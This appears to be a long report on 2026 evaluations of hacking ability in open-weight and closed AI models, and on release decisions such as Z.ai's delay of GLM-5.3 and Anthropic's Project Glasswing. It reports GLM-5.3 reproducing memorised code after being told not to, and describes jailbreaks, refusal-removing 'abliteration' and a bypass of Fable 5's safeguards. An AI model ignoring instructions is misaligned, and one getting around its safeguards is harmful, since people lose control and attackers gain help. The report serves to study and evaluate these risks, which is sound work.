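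Closed developers also have far more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues relied partly on donated chips, and they limited how much they trained their models so that they could run more filtering experiments. A frontier company could test whether filtering still works on a model hundreds of times larger. But if it kept the results private, open-weight developers, who have fewer other safeguards, could not learn from them.

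EleutherAI explains that it could be relatively transparent about *Deep Ignorance* because the knowledge it removed was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It still did not publish the documents it filtered out. If a filter targeted real weapons knowledge, publishing the removed documents would give people a collection of hazardous material, and publishing the search terms would help them find more. A developer could let AISI or CAISI inspect such a filter in private, but other researchers could not repeat the inspection the way Rosati and colleagues repeated the tests on *Deep Ignorance*.

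## GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: outside tests of strong open-weight models

Z.ai's documents for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. The company disclosed little more about the safety of GLM-5.2, whose weights it published on 16 June 2026. It released no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Most of what the public learned about the model's dangers therefore came from outsiders, including AISI, CAISI, the non-profit SaferAI and the security company Irregular.

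### How well GLM-5.2 could hack

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores out of 100:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
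| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to attack it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of 16 achievements that the model reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 includes partial progress, so it doesn't mean that the model fully exploited a fifth of the flaws.

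GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions but scored far below it on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it. Leaked answers may have helped GLM-5.2 with the science questions, but those questions do little to distinguish strong models, since all four models score above 90 on them.

Soon after GLM-5.2 launched, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agent work, at about half the cost. CAISI ranked it lower, as comparable to Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in cyber tasks and to GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) across all subjects.

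CAISI based these rankings on item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and chooses the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. The method can compare models tested on different tasks, but a single score cannot show that a model is good at short tasks and poor at long ones.

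In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually required more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

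AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

Irregular ran its own copy of the weights and found the same weakness. According to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved three demanding short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks and none of the open-ended searches for flaws in real software. It often got through the early stages of an attack but failed to build on them. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar technical skill but did better on the multi-stage attacks.

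### Four to seven months

AISI estimates from its two sets of tests that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released almost seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

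The gap gives defenders time to use a strong closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a comparable one. AISI did not assume that open-weight models would keep up. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 had only reached the level from before those jumps.

Attackers also care about price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although the extra attempts wouldn't help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

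The gap also doesn't measure which requests each model will carry out. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get versions with them on. GLM-5.2 may therefore have been the most useful model an attacker could get for some hacking tasks.

### Whether GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests

SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. CAISI's results seem to contradict SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2, since the model refused most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests and was moderately resistant to jailbreaks.

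The wording of the requests probably explains most of the difference. Many hacking tasks are legitimate unless the person has a bad purpose, so CAISI wrote 30 questions that each stated a bad purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The model never refused the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for an exploit without mentioning any intent to misuse it. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the ExploitBench tasks.

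An attacker can leave the purpose out of a request, and needs no jailbreak if the model then complies. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore mostly stop people who state a harmful purpose. Defenders also benefit from this leniency, because they build exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The same leniency helped Hugging Face in its July investigation.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models, so it must have refused some of them. The results may differ because SaferAI's dual-use tasks looked more harmless. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so some answers may have been wrong.

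GLM-5.2 also resisted all the published attacks that CAISI used to try to hijack it through emails, calendar entries and documents. This resistance protects people who use the model as an assistant, but it doesn't stop users who intend harm. CAISI tested the model only with its trained refusals intact. Anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

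### Kimi K3's results on exploits

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. CAISI's own earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, so a difference of a few points may come from how the testers ran the benchmark.

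Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable American models achieved it with 20 on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. For an attacker who can try ten times, that one success matters more than the average result. But the simulation had no active defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers had deliberately left a route to the end. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts.

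In an assessment they called preliminary, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model very capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

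*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the results of Z.ai's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding software flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. CyberGym measures whether a model can find known flaws in source code and prove that they exist by triggering an error. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

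Another benchmark, ExploitGym, measures attack-building. GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks within a budget labelled six hours, compared with 247 for the Anthropic model (Mythos 5 in eWeek's account, Fable 5 in others). An analysis by the Italian technology company noze, *GLM-5.3*, found that the six hours were not clock time, because Z.ai had adjusted the budget for how fast each model produces text. Z.ai had also measured only three models itself, all Chinese, so the closed models' results came from elsewhere.

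Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with enough computing power and skill could have tried the same thing. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training, but a government might be able to. The outside tests covered GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it and did not measure how much further training could improve its hacking. OpenAI had tried to measure this for gpt-oss by training a version of the model for hacking.

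News reports said only that the security partners with access during the two weeks were vetted. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of Z.ai's partners in earlier field tests, including Tsinghua University, Nankai University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. Researchers from Tsinghua founded Z.ai, so not all of these partners were independent of the company. The field tests found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and Z.ai set up a public ledger to disclose them. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

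The delay applied to the full model's weights. Paying customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, although the company reserved its most sensitive hacking features for vetted partners. Z.ai had apparently also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, during the delay.

On 17 August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the announcement of GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He could still be right even though OpenAI competes with such models and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. Also in August, according to Axios, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers were already using such tools,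 but not that GLM-5.3 would make their attacks more successful.

### The release and its licence

Z.ai released the weights on schedule. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company announced them on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. noze dates their publication to 25 August, so Z.ai may have uploaded the files before announcing them. The company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, but 凤凰网's report gives no findings from it. The vetted partners may have found nothing alarming, or Z.ai may have fixed what they found.

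The GLM-5.3 licence requires companies with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. Z.ai decides what to review. This could improve safety for people who use GLM-5.3 through one of the biggest cloud companies. Smaller hosts are exempt, and the standard MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

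In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had said it was adding safeguards against malicious requests, so either these were weak or two weeks was too little time to improve them much.

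Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives more of Anthropic's results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 4% of 100 harder tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed them all. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

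Anthropic then gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model turned them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. This is perhaps the most worrying result for defenders, because many companies take more than eight hours to install an update and Flash was the version Z.ai released with the fewest conditions.

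Anthropic sells closed models and had an interest in these findings, but other evidence supports them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

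Irregular's results were less alarming. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of the tasks. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* noted that leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. GLM-5.3 was better than its predecessor at sustaining an attack, but still far behind those closed models.

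Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent discoveries relied on memory. When the model was asked to find flaws in open-source software, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In another test, the model reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to. Pogorelec (2026) reported the findings in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, but that headline fits only the second test, in which the model broke an instruction.

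This casts some doubt on the CyberGym score, because that benchmark uses known flaws. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and blocked most of the internet to prevent cheating, but it could not remove what the model had memorised. Memorisation does not explain how Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws with GLM-5.3. And an attacker whose target has not installed a patch may not care whether the model discovered the flaw or remembered it.

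### Newer measurements of the gap

Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI has since measured the gap with an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimates so far are:

| Source | Open-weight model | What was compared | Gap |
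|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |

AISI and Barry used different tests, so we can't conclude that the gap widened over the summer. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench less than five months after Anthropic announced it, but was much further behind on Irregular's long attacks. The gap depends on the kind of attack, so an organisation worried about quick exploits for unpatched software has less time to prepare than one worried about a long autonomous intrusion.

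### Which tests needed the weights

Testers didn't need the weights to measure how well these models hack or how often they refuse. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, presumably through a hosted service, and found that it could complete a simulated attack. CAISI also tested the closed American models through cloud services. Ordinary customers cannot get the versions it tested, which lacked the outer safeguards, so CAISI needed the developers' cooperation.

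Because GLM-5.2's weights were available, CAISI could examine the model without Z.ai's permission and without sending Z.ai any private test questions. It could also be sure which model it was testing. But its results might not apply to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

One experiment did require the weights. Kumari describes how Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", a way of editing the weights to suppress refusals. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work. An attacker can make the same change, so testing only the hosted model would have missed the version most useful to criminals. A closed developer could run this experiment on its own model, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the result.

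### What a warning or a delay can change

Testers find serious flaws in closed models too. The Next Web reported that the non-profit FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies could add new filters in response, but they might not.

A tester who finds the same problem in published weights has fewer options. The developer can change its own service and train the next version differently, and other hosts can add classifiers. The tester can report newly found flaws to the makers of the affected software and warn defenders about what attackers can now do. None of this changes the copies people have already downloaded. By 2 September, noze had counted more than 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,000 of Flash, and volunteers had made compressed versions for smaller machines. Z.ai's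 model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), later showed 442,000 downloads of the full model, which anyone could download without approval.

Timing therefore matters more for open weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after Z.ai announced the weights, and Anthropic's came after a month. Both could help defenders, but neither could affect the release. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before the weights, but Moonshot had already promised a date, and that left very little time to persuade it to change its plans.

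Two weeks are enough for a useful evaluation, since AISI and CAISI produced their preliminary results for Kimi K3 in one week. A developer can also use the time to find gaps in its safeguards or warn software makers about the flaws its model has found. Those makers then have to write patches, and their users have to install them. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos pointed out that hospitals can't adapt in a week the way ransomware gangs can. A two-week delay gives defenders only about 7% to 12% more time than a gap of four to seven months already does.

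Defenders outside Z.ai's group of partners gained even less. They could use the hosted model, but not the features reserved for partners. Giving more defenders early access would help, but it would also make it more likely that an attacker got it too.

Before the evaluation was finished, Z.ai also announced how long it would delay releasing the weights. Under the tiered approach that Özcan and colleagues favour, a bad result would mean keeping the weights private for longer or restricting who could have them. Z.ai may have been willing to wait longer if its partners had found something serious. But customers expected the weights by the end of August, and GLM-5.3's closest open-weight rival, Kimi K3, was already available for download.

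## Project Glasswing: restricted access to a closed model

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Four months earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that would limit access to about 50 organisations, which would use the model to find flaws in important software.

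### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*, Anthropic did not train it specifically for cybersecurity and attributed the model's hacking skill to its ability to write code and reason.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary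 user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

Anthropic expected other companies to build models like Mythos Preview soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also had no safeguards it trusted to stop customers from misusing its own model. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude model before offering models like Mythos Preview more widely.

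### Who got access

Anthropic named 11 partners at the launch. Nine were technology companies: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

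In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company worked with the US government on the expansion. Its announcement did not name the new members.

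Later that month, a US government order temporarily suspended access to the model's successor, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, a public version that blocked risky cyber work. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot send the model their own prompts, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of more direct access.

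### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 3,900 serious ones

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published the first detailed results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026):

- The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.
- Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202.
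- They judged 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6%) to be real.
- They confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had thought. To estimate how many serious flaws the full list contained, Anthropic assumed that the unchecked ones would hold up as well as the checked ones:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,870

Its statement that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws comes from this formula. People had confirmed only 1,094 of them. If the firms began with the most convincing reports, the rest would contain fewer serious flaws than the formula predicts. Duplicates could also inflate the estimate. But the estimate leaves out the 16,817 suspected flaws that the model rated medium or low, and some of those may be more serious than their ratings suggest.

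The partners also searched their own software and, in a separate count, found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Most of the details remain secret while the partners make repairs. Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

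By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard, which counts flaws of every severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) recorded the equivalent figures for May:

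| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the unpatched flaws may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without an outside check. The November figures also include flaws that other Claude models found.

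The number of repairs is disputed. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). It is unclear why this count is so much lower than the dashboard's 629.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design and release a patch, and users have to install it. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks.

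In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that many maintainers had only just received their reports, since its policy usually gives them 90 days before it publishes the details. That explanation was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than half of the reports made by that date would still have had no patch, though some of those reports were probably duplicates or mistakes.

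Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

### What the maintainers said

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. They were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people.

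Anthropic also lacked enough people to check its findings. On 8 October it said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive all the findings. The total on the dashboard later fell to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting reports it had withdrawn and the many that duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers must therefore have received more than one report of the same flaw.

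Anthropic also introduced OSS Scanner, which scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, was one of the first to describe the experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) had reported in May that Mythos Preview found exactly one security flaw in curl, and he called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

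OSS Scanner sent the curl team 45 reports of security flaws on 5 November. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the weakness it described. Stenberg found the reports too long, and the team usually had to write the fixes itself. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

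These results help explain why Anthropic reports that 94% of checked findings are real while maintainers complain about their quality. In curl, 91% of the 45 reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a security flaw by the project's standards. Anthropic's 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach them.

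Curl is probably a harder test than most projects. Many people had already used AI to look for bugs in it, its maintainers had confirmed 81 security flaws during 2026, and they had recently raised their standard for what counts as one.

### Could openly available models find the same flaws?

Withholding Mythos Preview would have achieved less if anyone could have found these flaws with a model they could download. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells a competing security system, tested this soon after the launch. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that he gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, a piece of code from the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw that Mythos Preview had found there, which let an attacker take over a machine remotely. Most failed on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, but gpt-oss-120b explained it fully.

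Fort had already selected the right piece of code, so the models' task was much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Some models also reported a vulnerability whether or not the code had one. When Fort showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three still called it vulnerable every time. Only gpt-oss-120b judged both the vulnerable and repaired versions correctly in every run.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, describes a harder test. Semgrep gave five public models the whole file containing each of the same two flaws, with eight attempts per file. None gave a fully correct answer. Three of the models were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. The test suggests that Mythos Preview was better than other models of the time, but it does not show that closed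 models have a general advantage.

Software that guides a model through the search can make a large difference. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that a simple scanning program had found the FreeBSD flaw using small models that searched without directions. The program also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

The most persuasive result came from the security specialist Niels Provos, who had added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. He built a system in which several AI agents propose possible flaws, run tests and record what they learn. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how the system, running on the open-weight GLM-5.1, found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. Nobody had reported the flaw before, so the model could not have learned the answer in training. Provos then used the closed Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was.

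Another system, *Code-Augur* (2026), used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had reported first. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. That price is for one successful search of a project known to contain the flaw, so we can't use it to estimate the cost of searching a thousand projects.

These tests show that open-weight models can find serious flaws when someone builds a good system around them, but not that they could have matched Mythos Preview's results across a thousand projects. In a fair comparison, an open-weight model would get the same projects and a similar budget, and the same firms would check its findings.

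The tests also provide little evidence about turning flaws into attacks, where Fort thought Mythos Preview was most clearly ahead. He argued that defenders need this ability less often than they need to find and patch flaws. If he is right, restricting the model kept a dangerous skill from attackers while doing fairly little harm to defenders. Provos thinks the harm is greater, since defenders need working demonstrations of an attack to rule out false alarms.

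### Time for defenders

Willison (2026), an independent programmer, responded to the launch by supporting the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. If Anthropic had released the model in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had patched them. Slow repairs strengthen this argument because defenders need more time.

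But defenders had less time than Anthropic had hoped. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no patch more than two months later. Large partners with their own security staff probably made better use of the delay than volunteers did.

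VulnCheck doubts that the danger was ever that great. It linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and for only two of them did it find evidence of use by attackers. This is weak evidence against the programme, because the programme was meant to fix flaws before attackers could use them.

### The power to choose

Even if every flaw in Glasswing were fixed, critics could still object that a private company decided whose software to protect first. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes helping defenders before a wider release as a welcome precedent, but raises the concern that Anthropic applied its own criteria without any agreed framework. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center think tank, argues more broadly that restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few companies, while governments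 and industry neglect making society more resistant to cyberattacks.

Organisations outside the programme had to rely on weaker models or wait for its members to share what they found. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself For Its Mythos Exclusion* complained that Europe had received no institutional access. The June expansion brought Glasswing to about 200 members, but Anthropic acknowledged when announcing it that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

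Restricted access also makes the programme hard to evaluate. Outside researchers could not use Mythos Preview, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes, so they could not repeat Anthropic's searches or measure how many false alarms the model raised. Anthropic has partly addressed this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not changed them, but this doesn't show that the finding was correct. In November the ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 suspected flaws.

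A developer can widen access to a model without making it public. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* contrasts Glasswing's small group of participants with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies the identities of people doing high-risk security work and reserves its most permissive models for invited researchers and teams. With such a program, more users could publish comparable results, and a small security team would not have to protect 100 million people to qualify. But OpenAI would still decide whom to trust, and each additional user might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

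## The withdrawal and repair of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse. By June it believed it had them, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards. Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned with a repair. Supporters of closed development argue that a company can recall and fix a model it hosts. Anthropic did both within three weeks, but the government forced the recall, and it may have protected very little.

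### From release to return

Outsiders had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials about the research.

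The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays David Sacks's account of the government's case, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and believed the order was a misunderstanding.

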